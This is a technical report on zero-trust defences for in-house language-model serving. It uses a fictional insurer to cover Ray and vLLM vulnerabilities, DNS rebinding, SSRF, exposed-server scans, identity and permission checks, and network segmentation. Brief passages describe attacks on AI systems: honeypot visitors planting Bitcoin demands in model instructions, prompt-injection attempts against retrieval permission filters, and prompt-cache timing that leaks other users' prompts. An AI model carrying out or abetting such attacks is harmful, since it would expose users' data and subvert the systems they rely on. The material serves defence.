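Checking identity at Ray itself is a better defence because it works however the request arrives. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a script from another site can't read or guess Ray's access token, so the attack would reach the interface and fail there. This is a good argument for zero trust in general, because the firewall, the loopback address and the browser's policy all relied on where a request appeared to come from, which the attacker could change.

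### A fix in November and attacks by August

Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, the same day as the advisory, fixed the flaw by replacing the label check with proper controls on requests from other websites. It also introduced the optional token. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to deal with it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes this as one of the shortest deadlines CISA sets.

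A patch for Ray had therefore been available for 264 days when CISA listed the flaw. The remaining problem was finding and replacing the old copies. Saglam suggests checking places that administrators tend to overlook: files that tie a project to a particular software version, the templates companies use to build containers and test machines, and long-running notebook environments.

The listing is good evidence that attackers have used the flaw, but the catalogue doesn't include the number of victims or how each attack happened. The listing is weak evidence that browser attacks are common, because an attacker who can already connect to an old Ray server doesn't need a browser.

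Saglam also advises developers to keep Ray on the loopback address unless another machine needs to reach it. That is sensible protection against other computers in the office, but it wouldn't have stopped this attack, which worked against the loopback address. Upgrading and turning on the token matter more. Browser makers have begun to restrict websites' access to local networks, 19 years, by OSV's count, after they learned of DNS rebinding. Chrome rolled back an earlier attempt, so administrators shouldn't rely on these restrictions.

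Other software shares Ray's weakness. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, reports that a widely used MCP programming kit had no default protection against DNS rebinding before version 1.24.0. In May 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-fvh2-gm75-j4j7* (2026) recorded a similar flaw in dynoxide, a package with a local MCP server. The flaw, inherited from another library, meant that the server processed requests addressed to a site name other than its own. Checking that name is a simple defence, because after rebinding the browser still sends the attacker's site name with each request.

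### Web applications that fetch the wrong address

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker sends requests through a company's server instead of an employee's browser. Suppose Fennick's customer website downloads repair estimates from links that policyholders paste in. An attacker pastes the address of a machine on the serving network. The website requests that address, and the internal firewall may allow the request because it comes from a Fennick machine. The firewall rule was written on the assumption that requests from company machines serve the company's purposes. If the website displays what it downloaded, the attacker can read the response. Even an error message or a delay may reveal whether a server exists at that address.

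Many SSRF flaws let the attacker choose only the address of a request, not its contents. That is enough to read a list of models from an open server but usually not to submit a Ray job. In a cloud, a better target is the metadata service, an internal address from which a rented machine can obtain its own credentials. If the website fetched and displayed those credentials, the attacker could use them to log in to other services.

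An attacker can also use a model server to send requests to internal addresses, because some servers download models from any address a user gives them. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran decoy Ollama servers and recorded almost 291,000 requests. Only ten asked a decoy to download a model from an internal address, such as the cloud metadata service or the decoy's own remote-login port. At least seven of the ten came from one source that was trying a series of known flaws. A request to download a model from the server's own login port is almost certainly deliberate.

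An application can reject internal addresses before fetching them, but DNS rebinding can defeat this check too. The application looks up the name, gets a public address and approves it. It then looks up the name again to connect and gets an internal address. GitLab's *GHSA-xq94-r468-qwgj* (2026) records this kind of bypass in OpenClaw, an AI agent. The remedy in *MCP-38* is to connect to the address from the first lookup.

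### Laptops, notebooks and build systems

An attacker who controls a machine with legitimate access can reach internal servers even when the network is set up correctly. If malware infects an administrator's laptop, the attacker can open every interface that the laptop can. Saglam therefore recommends keeping Ray's network boundary as tight as possible. At Fennick, that means asking, for instance, whether the monitoring server needs to reach Ray's job interface.

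Notebook servers are attractive targets, but few seem to be open to outsiders without a login. Hou and colleagues found 24,531 public entries for Jupyter Notebook, the most common notebook software, but only 1,626 answered any request without a login. None of the 13 interfaces for managing sessions and running code worked in their tests. Jupyter has asked for a token or password by default for years, which probably explains much of this. Fennick's notebook server is more at risk from a stolen account or a data scientist who installs a malicious package than from an outsider connecting without a login.

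A build system, which automatically assembles and tests software, gives an attacker a less direct way in. Suppose Fennick uses one to prepare the software for its GPU machines:

1. A developer updates an outside package that the project uses.
2. The build system downloads the package and runs its installation code.
3. If an attacker has tampered with the package, the attacker's code now runs on the build system, with whatever credentials it holds.
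4. The code alters the finished software, and the GPU machines install it at the next update.

The attacker never has to connect to a GPU machine. Most of the code that Fennick's build system runs comes from other people, although Fennick assumed that the system runs only Fennick's code.

### Counting the exposed servers

Three large studies have measured exposed model servers from the outside. They can detect servers left open by a careless setting, a firewall rule or a tunnel, but not networks that an attacker could enter through a browser, a web application or a laptop.

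The broadest study is *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), an early version of their 2026 paper. In April 2025 they searched FOFA, an index of machines connected to the internet, for typical ports, page titles and other signs of 15 software packages. They found 320,102 services, more than 40% of them on plain HTTP, which sends data unencrypted. They then sent requests without a login to samples of these services. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) answered, compared with 10 of 362 vLLM servers (just under 3%).

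Hou and colleagues dropped the 80% figure in the peer-reviewed version, which reports the same 309 answers from a sample of 877, or 35%. They found that more than half of those answers were generic replies with no real content. Without those, the rate was 15%. They then tested all 155,423 Ollama entries and got answers from 22,831, again about 15%. The rate for vLLM fell to 0.3%. Ollama servers still answered far more often than vLLM servers, but the later figures are the better ones to cite.

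The comparison with vLLM is also weak because many of the entries counted as vLLM may not be vLLM servers. Hou and colleagues identified vLLM partly by its name in a page title, which would also match a web page about vLLM. Of the 6,077 vLLM entries, 5,775 were on port 443, the usual port for encrypted websites, and only 189 were on vLLM's default port. Some companies do put vLLM behind a proxy on port 443. However, nearly all of the 28,445 entries for Jan, a desktop chat program whose name is also a common first name, were on port 443 too. If many of the vLLM entries weren't vLLM servers, the low response rate doesn't show that vLLM's users are careful.

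Duplicates are another problem. One obscure domain accounts for 6,206 entries behind two addresses, and it supposedly runs ComfyUI, Jan, vLLM and five other packages. Together with eight more domains that follow the same pattern, it supplies 7,171 of the 15,219 ComfyUI entries and more than half of those for llama.cpp, a program for running compressed models. Hou and colleagues suspect automated hosting from templates. But the addresses belong to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other people's websites, so a few machines reachable under thousands of names could produce the same result. Hou and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 2.8% of entries were false matches, which seems low given these patterns.

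### Servers over a year and servers on one day

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a commercial internet-scanning company, tracked Ollama servers for 293 days and recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. That total covers the whole period, so it doesn't show how many servers were open at once. They saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts, each seen more than 100 times, accounted for three quarters of all sightings. Home internet providers also sometimes change their customers' addresses, so the total may include the same machine more than once.

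Counts from a single day are much smaller. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts in one day, over half of them in one Amazon network. Most of the Amazon hosts appeared to run 49 or more services, which is typical of decoys. When Censys excluded hosts with more than 45 services, about 10,600 remained.

| Study | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in a search index, April 2025 | 155,423, of which 22,831 answered |
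| SentinelLABS | Every host seen over 293 days | 175,108, of which about 23,000 persisted |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| LeakIX | Servers open in February 2026 | 12,269 |

These figures are more consistent than they first appear, because the much larger totals count servers that appeared and disappeared over many months. Elzer and colleagues cite two more figures that fit this pattern, nearly 20,000 Ollama servers in the search engine Shodan and a cumulative 152,137 in another team's scans over 362 days. Probably between 10,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers are open at any one time, depending on how many are decoys.

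Fewer still will run a model for a stranger. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 hosts, using model names each host had listed, and about 1,500 answered at least one. SentinelLABS reports that 48% of hosts advertised "tool calling", the ability of a model to request actions from other software, and regards this as a serious risk. But the label only shows that the model supports tool calling, not that the owner has connected any tools, so the share of hosts that could act on other systems may be much lower.

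Researchers also have trouble telling whose servers these are. SentinelLABS traced 56% of hosts to telecom networks, which include home internet providers, but a different classification put telecom and residential networks at 32%, level with the largest cloud companies. Hou and colleagues say they couldn't tell companies from hobbyists. In the Censys data, about 87% of running models took up less than 10 gigabytes and 0.07% took up more than 500, while Fennick's takes up 800. Companies run small models too, but these sizes suggest that the typical server is more like a home computer or an abandoned experiment than a cluster like Fennick's.

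Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, counting a server only if it had an open port, gave a reply typical of the software and supplied details of a model. They confirmed one Ollama server among 281.9 million devices, mostly home routers and similar equipment. They hadn't expected many, since routers rarely run language models, and they warn against applying the result to the wider internet. Their method would be more informative on the cloud networks where most company servers are.

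### What attackers do when they find one

Elzer and colleagues studied attackers by running four decoys from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama but contained no model. Two were in a Frankfurt data centre and two were on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers, and the other kept track of earlier requests and could answer simple questions. In 84 days the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Even the quietest received about 240 requests a day, so an administrator who opens a port by mistake can't expect it to go unnoticed for long.

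Most of this was probing. About 79% of requests were only for the software version or information about the models. Most questions to the supposed model were simple tests of whether it worked, such as multiplying two numbers. Elzer and colleagues recorded 3,983 attempts to download, upload, create or delete models. Of these, 3,832 were downloads from only 45 addresses, and many of these downloads also looked like tests of what the server would allow.

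Some visitors clearly meant harm. They tried to install cryptocurrency miners through the files that define a model. 55 download requests contained file paths, some of which pointed to cloud credentials or login keys. In 27 requests, the attacker tried to insert a demand for Bitcoin into the model's instructions so that the owner's chatbot would ask for money.

The total number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. A single address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the typical address sent two or three to each decoy it visited. Some of the traffic came from legitimate research scanners, possibly including the ones that produced the counts above. The decoys also had no internal network behind them, so Elzer and colleagues couldn't observe what an attacker would do after getting in, which matters most for zero trust.

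### What a scan can't reach

Internet scans cannot reach servers inside private networks. If every machine at Fennick accepted Ray jobs from every other without a password, these studies would count none of them. The exposed servers are also not a fair sample of internal ones, because the sample leaves out companies with working firewalls. We therefore can't use the finding that 15% of Ollama entries answered strangers to estimate the share of internal model servers that lack a login. That share could well be higher, given the developers' advice to rely on the network for protection.

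Penetration tests and cloud audits can provide this information. In a penetration test, a company hires someone to attack it, often starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. The tester records which model servers respond and which will run code. A cloud audit checks the provider's records of firewall rules, public addresses and permissions, so it can find the engineer's forgotten rule without connecting to anything. It would probably miss a tunnel and wouldn't cover machines on the company's own premises.

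Fennick can do a simple version itself in an afternoon. Someone logs in to the notebook server, tries every port on the other machines, and writes down which ports respond without requiring a credential. They then repeat this from an administrator's laptop, the customer website and the build system, since those are the places where an outsider would start.

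## Checking identity and permission on each model request

Once Fennick has listed the ports that respond without a credential, it has to decide what each caller must prove and what each caller may do. The gateway and policy server already check employees' requests, but gpu-1 still accepts any request that reaches it. Fennick can extend the checks to gpu-1 with a sidecar proxy, a small program that runs beside the model server, receives its incoming traffic and passes on only permitted requests. Companies with many programs usually manage these proxies through a service mesh, which distributes certificates and rules to them.

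### One request with every check in place

The claims employee again asks the model to summarise a file:

1. The employee logs in with a password and a hardware key. Fennick's login service issues a signed token with the employee's name, department and an expiry time.
2. The laptop signs a fresh message with a private key stored in its security chip, which proves that it is a Fennick machine. Rose and colleagues consider a user's credentials insufficient to authenticate a device, and this step stops a thief from using a stolen password on another computer.
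3. As before, the gateway asks the policy server for a decision, and the policy server approves.
4. The gateway exchanges the login token for an internal one, which names the employee and the claims application and expires after five minutes.
5. The gateway opens a mutual TLS connection to the sidecar on gpu-1, or reuses a recent one.
6. The sidecar confirms that the caller is the gateway, verifies the signature on the internal token and checks that the rules permit this operation. It then hands the request to vLLM on the same machine.
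7. The gateway and the sidecar each log the employee, the calling program, the operation and the decision under a shared request number. They leave out the prompt, so the log doesn't become another copy of the medical report.

In step 5, each side sends a certificate that contains its name and public key and is signed by an authority both sides trust. Each side then signs part of the exchange with the matching private key. Someone who copied only the certificate couldn't do this, because the private key is never sent over the network.

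NIST's 2020 tenets don't specify how often to repeat such checks. NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023), which covers applications made of many cooperating programs, is more specific. Ideally, programs would authenticate to each other on every request, but NIST considers that this would slow responses too much. It accepts one check per connection if the connection is short, usually no longer than the certificate's lifetime and sometimes only 15 to 30 minutes. A connection that stays open for weeks would not meet this standard. The user's permission must still be checked on every request. NIST recommends the exchange in step 4 because authenticating the user's session at every hop is impractical at scale, while any program can check a signed token locally.

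### How a program gets an identity

The gateway needs a private key and a certificate to do any of this. An administrator could put a key file on the machine, but anyone who copied the file could pose as the gateway. Locking the file with a password only creates another secret to store.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, avoids the stored secret, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE has a central server, which issues identities, and an agent on each machine. Following SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the gateway would get its identity like this:

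1. An administrator registers a rule on the SPIRE server: a program that runs under the user account "gateway" on the gateway machine gets the identity "gateway".
2. The agent on that machine starts and proves which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. At Fennick it could use a key locked in the machine's security chip. On a rented Amazon machine it would present an identity document from Amazon, which the server checks with Amazon.
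3. The server gives the agent an identity of its own and the rules that apply to this machine.
4. The agent obtains certificates for the programs in those rules and keeps them ready.
5. The gateway program contacts the agent through a local connection, without a password. The agent gets the program's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the user account, file location or similar facts. This is workload attestation.
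6. The agent compares these facts with the rules and hands over the matching certificate and private key.

Attestation identifies a program only as precisely as its rules allow. Most model-serving software is written in Python, and the operating system may report the Python interpreter as the executable file for both vLLM and a script that an intruder has uploaded. A rule based on that file alone would give both the same identity. Fennick should therefore run each program under its own user account or in its own container.

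Attestation also doesn't detect when an intruder has taken over a legitimate program, so the program keeps receiving valid certificates. An intruder with full control of gpu-1 could probably obtain every identity registered for that machine. But the SPIRE server sends each agent only the rules for its own machine, so this intruder couldn't pose as the tuning server and write to the registry. Whoever controls the SPIRE server can issue any identity, so it needs protection at least as strong as the policy server's.

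### Why credentials should expire

A stolen key lets a thief impersonate the program it belongs to. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* addresses this with short-lived keys, which a thief can't use after they expire. If someone copies a static key from an old Fennick backup and nobody notices for 90 days, the thief can use it that whole time. A certificate with a one-hour lifetime would probably have expired before the thief opened the backup. Ray's shared token has the same weakness as the static key.

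Expiry helps much less against an intruder who remains on the machine, because the agent will supply a new certificate every hour. Expiry also makes Fennick dependent on the SPIRE server. If that server fails for longer than the certificates last, programs can no longer open connections, and very short lifetimes make this more likely.

Tokens like the one in step 4 are weaker than certificates because the sender transmits the whole credential, and anyone who captures it can reuse it until it expires. SPIFFE therefore recommends certificates wherever possible, but allows tokens where a proxy that reads requests sits between two programs. Fennick's gateway is such a proxy. The laptop's mutual TLS connection ends at the gateway, and gpu-1 receives the gateway's certificate, so the employee's identity has to be sent separately.

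### A permission for each operation

Knowing the caller is of little use if every known caller may do everything. Fennick's rules for gpu-1 could look like this:

| Operation | Where the request goes | Who may send it | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model a question | vLLM, /v1/chat/completions | The claims application, for a logged-in claims employee | Company laptop with current updates |
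| List the available models | vLLM, /v1/models | The claims application and the monitoring server | None |
| Load or delete a model or adapter | vLLM's loading addresses and the server's start-up settings | The two administrators | Specially secured machine |
| Submit a job | Ray's job interface | One administrator, with the other's approval | Permission lasts one hour |
| Anything else | All other addresses | Nobody | None |

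Suppose Fennick instead protects all four operations with one key and builds it into the claims application. Several hundred laptops then hold a key that lets its holder replace the model, although only two people need to do that. An intruder could get the key by compromising any one of those laptops. The log would show that someone used the key, but not who, and Fennick couldn't cancel it for one user without locking out the rest.

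vLLM's built-in key has much of this problem. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, the same key covers asking questions, listing models and loading adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The developers keep adapter loading off by default and want only trusted administrators to have access to it, but the key can't distinguish an administrator from a claims employee.

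An ordinary firewall can't enforce the table either, because questions, listings and adapter changes all arrive on the same port. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) gives the example of a login program that needs to look up users in a second program, which also creates users on the same port. If access is restricted only by port, an attacker who takes over the login program can create a permanent account for themselves. The proxy therefore has to read the method and address in each request.

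A Ray job can run any code, so anyone with permission to submit jobs can in effect do everything else in the table, even actions it doesn't allow them. Fennick should therefore grant that permission for an hour at a time.

### When a program acts for an employee

Suppose Fennick adds a search service that finds relevant passages in the claims files and gives them to the model along with the employee's question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The easiest way to build it is to give the service one account that can read every file. An employee in motor claims then asks about recent back injuries and receives a passage from someone's disability claim. The file store correctly checked the search service's permissions, but no component checked whether the employee was allowed to read that file. Security engineers call such a service a "confused deputy", a program with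 broad rights that someone with fewer rights can use to get around their limits.

In *Securing the Agent* (2026), Arceo and Narsing, two Red Hat engineers, tested how easily a search can return documents the user isn't allowed to see. They created 300 documents for three fictional departments and ran 300 searches in which a user from one department looked for another's documents. Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage. With the filter, none did. The filter also prevented leaks in 90 attempts at prompt injection, the use of crafted text to manipulate a model, because the forbidden passages never reached the model. The results show that ranking by relevance alone offers essentially no protection, but they don't show how often ordinary questions would leak something, because every search deliberately looked for another department's documents.

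If the filter runs on the employee's laptop, an attacker who compromises the laptop can skip it. If it runs on the server but only after the search, the results may be useless. Arceo and Narsing tested a database that retrieved five times as many passages as needed and then discarded the forbidden ones. The search found all the relevant passages when the database held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000, because nearly all the passages it retrieved belonged to other departments. They recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

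For the filter to work, the search service has to pass on the employee's identity. A standard called OAuth token exchange provides a way to do this:

1. The search service receives the employee's token with the question.
2. It presents that token to the login service, together with proof of its own identity, and requests a token for the file store.
3. The login service checks whether this program may act for this employee. As Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* explains, the employee's token can list the programs that may.
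4. The login service issues a short-lived token that names both the employee and the search service.
5. The file store releases a file only if the employee may read it and the search service may fetch it.

If the search service then calls another agent, the next token can record that agent too, so the log shows the whole chain. Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* contrasts this delegation with impersonation. Under impersonation, the program appears to be the employee, and the file store may have no record that a program was involved. Arcjet would reserve impersonation for older systems that can't handle anything else.

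Delegation reduces the damage from a break-in, but the damage can still be large. Suppose Fennick has 90,000 claims files and each employee can read 2,000. If the search service has a broad account, an intruder in the service can copy all 90,000 files at once. With delegation, the intruder can reach only the files that are open to employees who use the service during the break-in. If 40 employees with no files in common use it in one day, the intruder can still reach 80,000 files by evening. But the theft is slower and leaves a more unusual pattern in the logs, so Fennick has a better chance of noticing it.

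*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes agents that act with a user's identity and intent from agents that run without active user involvement. An agent that sorts new claims overnight is the second kind, so it needs its own account, limited to new claims. NIST is still working on its advice about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft plan in February, which drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

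### What the checks cost

Suppose all the checks on a request take 5 milliseconds. An employee who waits 3 seconds for a summary would wait about 0.2% longer. But the search service also makes embedding calls, in which a small model converts a passage into a list of numbers for the database to compare. If such a call takes 10 milliseconds, the same checks make it 50% longer. Indexing a million passages one after another would take an extra 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Fennick could reduce the added time to 50 seconds by sending 100 passages per request.

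A delay of five milliseconds is realistic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) reports a similar median for a relay that forwards requests to commercial models from inside protected hardware. Most of the delay comes from sending messages to other machines and waiting for replies. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a policy decision on the gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with a reported 53 milliseconds for a lookup in a remote cloud registry. Signing and verification took roughly 0.2 milliseconds in *Authenticated Workflows* (2026). Arceo and Narsing measured about 14 milliseconds for contacting the authentication server and less than one for evaluating the rules.

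The overhead of service meshes varies more widely. Sun (2024), who works for a mesh vendor, compared traffic with and without Istio, a popular open-source mesh, at a light load of 100 requests per second. Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Comparison of Service Mesh Frameworks*, tested four meshes at 3,200 requests per second. Their results list Istio twice, once for its older version, which runs a sidecar for each program, and once for its newer "ambient" version, which runs one shared proxy per machine.

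| Measurement | Added time | Share of a 3-second answer | Share of a 10-millisecond embedding call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun: Istio ambient, average | 0.16 ms | 0.005% | 1.6% |
| *The Proxy Knows Too Much*: relay, median | 5.7 ms | 0.2% | 57% |
| Arceo and Narsing: routing and authentication in front of vLLM | about 19 ms | 0.6% | 190% |
| Bremler Barr and colleagues: Istio ambient | 30 ms | 1% | 300% |
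| Bremler Barr and colleagues: Linkerd | 80 ms | 2.7% | 800% |
| Bremler Barr and colleagues: Cilium | 220 ms | 7.3% | 2,200% |
| Bremler Barr and colleagues: Istio with sidecars | 370 ms | 12% | 3,700% |

The last four rows don't reflect Fennick's likely load. They give the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, on small machines under heavy load. If Fennick's 600 employees each ask 20 questions in an eight-hour day, gpu-1 receives about 0.4 requests per second, several thousand times fewer than in the test. Requests would rarely queue at a proxy, so Fennick's overhead should be closer to that in the top rows. *Dissecting Service Mesh Overheads* (2022) found that the overhead of a single mesh configuration varies by orders of magnitude between applications, so Fennick has good reason to measure its own.

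Mutual TLS causes little of the delay in the slower meshes. When Bremler Barr and colleagues turned it on without a mesh, 99th-percentile latency rose by at most 3%, although client-side processor and memory use rose by up to 100%. Much of Istio's delay came from its sidecars reading the contents of each request, which they did by default. Mostafaei and Van Liempd found that inspecting requests in Cilium roughly tripled latency, and that reading the contents accounted for 62% to 77% of the increase.

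This is a problem for Fennick because a proxy has to read requests to enforce the permission table. The configurations with the least overhead identify the calling program but not the operation it wants. According to Istio's *Performance and Scalability* page, ambient mode needs an additional proxy, called a waypoint, to check the operation. Mostafaei and Van Liempd propose moving the check into the receiving application, which has to read the request anyway. Their prototype had the lowest latency of the four systems they compared, but it is for Java applications and wouldn't work in vLLM as it stands. For text generation, Fennick can accept the overhead of a full check. For embedding calls, it could check the operation once per batch.

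### Ports that bypass the gateway

The checks apply only to requests that pass through them. NIST's 2023 text requires enforcement points that nobody can bypass, and a default installation on gpu-1 may not meet that requirement. vLLM has an optional second interface for other programs, gRPC, which runs on its own port without authentication or encryption. Anyone who reaches it can get answers from the model, pause it, start a weight update if the server has that feature configured, or shut down a server that vLLM manages. A sidecar that guards only the main vLLM port doesn't protect the gRPC interface or Ray's dashboard, which also has its own port.

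Fennick should make vLLM's main interface listen only on the loopback address, behind the sidecar, and close or guard every other port. The sidecar should accept connections only from the gateway. Red Hat recommends this arrangement in a 2025 guide to service meshes for AI, using the example of a compromised public website that could otherwise call the model directly. The data scientists would then also have to send their requests through the gateway, which would close the route from the notebook server to the model.

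The gateway should pass only requests to the addresses in the table, because a list of forbidden addresses goes out of date whenever a new version of vLLM adds one. Plug-ins are a particular risk because they can add addresses or replace the code behind an existing one.

### A model server that can't tell its users apart

vLLM doesn't distinguish between individual users, even when every request passes through the gateway. It only checks the key, if there is one. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* likewise recommends leaving user authorisation to a proxy in front of the model server. LiteLLM, a gateway for language models, can issue separate keys to developers so that they don't need direct access to vLLM. The gateway can then identify who sent each request, but the model server's logs don't include this information, so Fennick can match the two records only by their shared request number.

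Step 4 uses a signed token instead of adding the employee's name to each request as plain text, because anyone who reached gpu-1 without going through the gateway could write any name there. The sidecar has to verify the token because vLLM won't.

Sharing one server can also let employees learn what is in each other's prompts, and login checks can't prevent this. vLLM stores its intermediate work on a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts with the same text, so the second answer begins sooner. An employee could guess the opening of a colleague's prompt, send it and measure the delay to find out whether the guess was right. vLLM's developers cite research in which this timing test was almost perfectly reliable for openings of just eight tokens (word fragments).

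vLLM can keep these stores apart if each request includes a secret value called a cache salt, and only requests with the same salt share stored work. The gateway is the natural place to add it, because the gateway knows which department the employee belongs to, and it should discard any salt that the sender supplies. vLLM's developers don't regard salts as full isolation, however, and recommend a separate server for each group that must be kept apart. For Fennick, a second copy of its 800-gigabyte model would mean buying at least three more GPU machines.

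## Separating and encrypting traffic between serving machines

Fennick's gateway and sidecar now check every question on its way to gpu-1, which then sends instructions to the other three GPU machines. Those three still act on any instruction they receive. Checks are harder to add between the GPU machines than anywhere else in the serving network, because these machines exchange far more messages and often use connections that ordinary firewalls and proxies can't inspect.

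### Why the fastest link is the hardest to check

In a common arrangement, each GPU computes part of every layer of the model. The GPUs must combine their partial results before any can continue, so a delay in one exchange delays them all.

A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer, slightly smaller than Fennick's, needs 160 exchanges for each token of text. If it normally produces a token in 25 milliseconds and a security measure adds 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) to each exchange, the measure adds 160 × 50 = 8,000 microseconds, or 8 milliseconds, to each token, an increase of 32%. With Fennick's 100 layers, the increase would be 10 milliseconds, or 40%. Unlike the gateway's checks, which delay an answer only once, this delay recurs with every token. A 300-word summary is about 400 tokens, so even 8 milliseconds per token would add 3.2 seconds.

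Many clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA) to keep these exchanges fast. The network card in one machine writes directly into the memory of another, often the GPU's own memory, and neither operating system handles the data. Sidecar proxies and the operating system's firewall rules act only on traffic that passes through the operating system, so they don't affect RDMA traffic. An administrator could block every unneeded port on gpu-2 and still leave its RDMA connection open.

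Fennick can still separate this traffic in the network hardware, either by giving the four machines' RDMA cards their own switch or by configuring a shared switch to connect those cards only to each other. This controls which machines can communicate, but not which programs on them send data or what they send. The programs could check each other's certificates when they set up the RDMA connection.

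### How much encryption slows the GPUs

Encrypting traffic between GPUs inside a single machine adds much less delay than in the example. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on B200 GPUs with and without encryption in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. At 160 exchanges per token, the extra 10.8 microseconds per exchange add up to 1.7 milliseconds, or 7% of the time for a token that takes 25 milliseconds to generate.

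The loss in actual serving was smaller still. With 32 simultaneous requests and answers of 2,048 tokens, throughput fell by 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. While a model writes an answer, its GPUs spend much of the time waiting for data from their own memory, which hides part of the delay. Reading the prompt involves larger exchanges whose delay can't be hidden, so throughput falls more when answers are short. The loss on eight GPUs was about 14% for 256-token answers and 10% for 512-token answers. The loss for Fennick's 400-token summaries would fall between those two figures if its hardware behaved the same way.

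Large transfers between GPUs also slow down. Throughput for the operation that adds up partial results fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16%, although Asad and Grunseid list it as 10%. Both work for a confidential computing company, which has an interest in low overhead figures, but they also publish the unfavourable results.

All these exchanges took place inside one machine. Whether a company's exchanges stay inside one machine depends on the size of the model and of the machine. Eight B200s have 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory in total, more than enough for Fennick's 800-gigabyte model. Fennick's machines are smaller, so its model has to span several. If Fennick replaced them with one larger machine, the exchanges between workers would no longer cross a network.

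Encryption would add less delay if each machine held a different group of layers, with layers 1 to 25 on gpu-1, layers 26 to 50 on gpu-2, and so on. The four GPUs within each machine would still exchange results twice per layer, but the machines would pass data to each other only four times per token, counting the return of the finished token to gpu-1. At 50 extra microseconds per transfer, encryption would add 0.2 milliseconds, less than 1% of the 25 milliseconds needed to generate a token, making mutual TLS between the machines practical. However, a single answer would take longer because the machines would work on each token in turn, although they could process other users' requests in the meantime.

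### One zone around the whole cluster

The usual compromise is to check traffic at the edge of the cluster but not inside it. This is a coarse form of microsegmentation, which means dividing a network into small zones and allowing only listed connections between them. It is coarse because the whole cluster is one zone.

Kubernetes has a built-in tool for this. It runs programs in pods, groups of one or more containers, and by default any pod can connect to any other. A network policy selects pods by their labels and lists the connections they may have. Once a policy covers a pod's incoming traffic, the pod accepts only the connections that some policy lists. Outgoing traffic works the same way, but administrators have to restrict it separately. If Fennick ran its GPU machines under Kubernetes, it would go about it like this:

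1. Give every serving pod on the four GPU machines the label "serving".
2. Create a policy that covers incoming and outgoing traffic for this label and lists no connections. The model stops working, because even the workers can't reach each other.
3. Add a policy that lets pods with the label connect to each other on every port.
4. Add the few connections that the cluster needs with the rest of the network.
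5. Log in to the notebook server and then to a worker, and confirm that all other connections fail.

The finished list is short:

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The sidecar on gpu-1 | Questions from employees |
| The administrators' secured machine | The sidecar on gpu-1 | Management |
| Monitoring server | One port on each GPU machine | Measurements |
| GPU machines | Weight store | Loading the model |
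| GPU machines | SPIRE server and internal DNS server | Certificates and names |
| GPU machines | Each other, on all ports | Worker traffic |

The notebook server and the tuning server aren't on the list, so an intruder on either can no longer submit a job to Ray directly. The GPU machines also aren't allowed to connect to the internet.

Step 5 is essential because Kubernetes only stores the policies, and a separate network plug-in enforces them. If the installed plug-in doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect. The policies may also not apply to pods that use the host machine's network directly, as some serving set-ups do for speed, and they don't control RDMA.

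Red Hat automates much of this in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI workloads. In what the company calls a controlled network environment, the platform creates network policies that keep other pods out of each Ray cluster, requires mutual TLS for all communication inside the cluster, and puts Ray's dashboard behind the platform's own login. A program issues and renews the certificates.

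The main advantage is that every Ray cluster gets these protections by default, whereas Ray's own token authentication is off unless someone turns it on. Mutual TLS also keeps out an intruder who has reached the cluster's network but has no certificate.

### What one compromised worker can reach

Suppose an intruder takes over gpu-3 through an unsafe message. The policies allow gpu-3 to connect to every port on the other three GPU machines, and its certificate is valid, so mutual TLS lets it in. Ray's developers say that TLS is no replacement for network isolation, and this case shows why. The intruder can now do the following:

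- Run programs on all four machines by submitting a Ray job.
- Read prompts and answers, including medical reports, from the memory of gpu-1.
- Alter the answers that employees receive.
- Copy the model, either by collecting its four parts or by downloading it from the weight store with a key that the launcher may have copied to every worker.

The intruder can't connect to the notebook server, the registry or the payment system, and can leave the zone only through the services that exchange data with gpu-3. The monitoring server, for instance, reads measurements from gpu-3, and an intruder could put malformed data in them to exploit a flaw in the monitoring software. An administrator can therefore use the list of permitted connections to see which other programs most urgently need patches.

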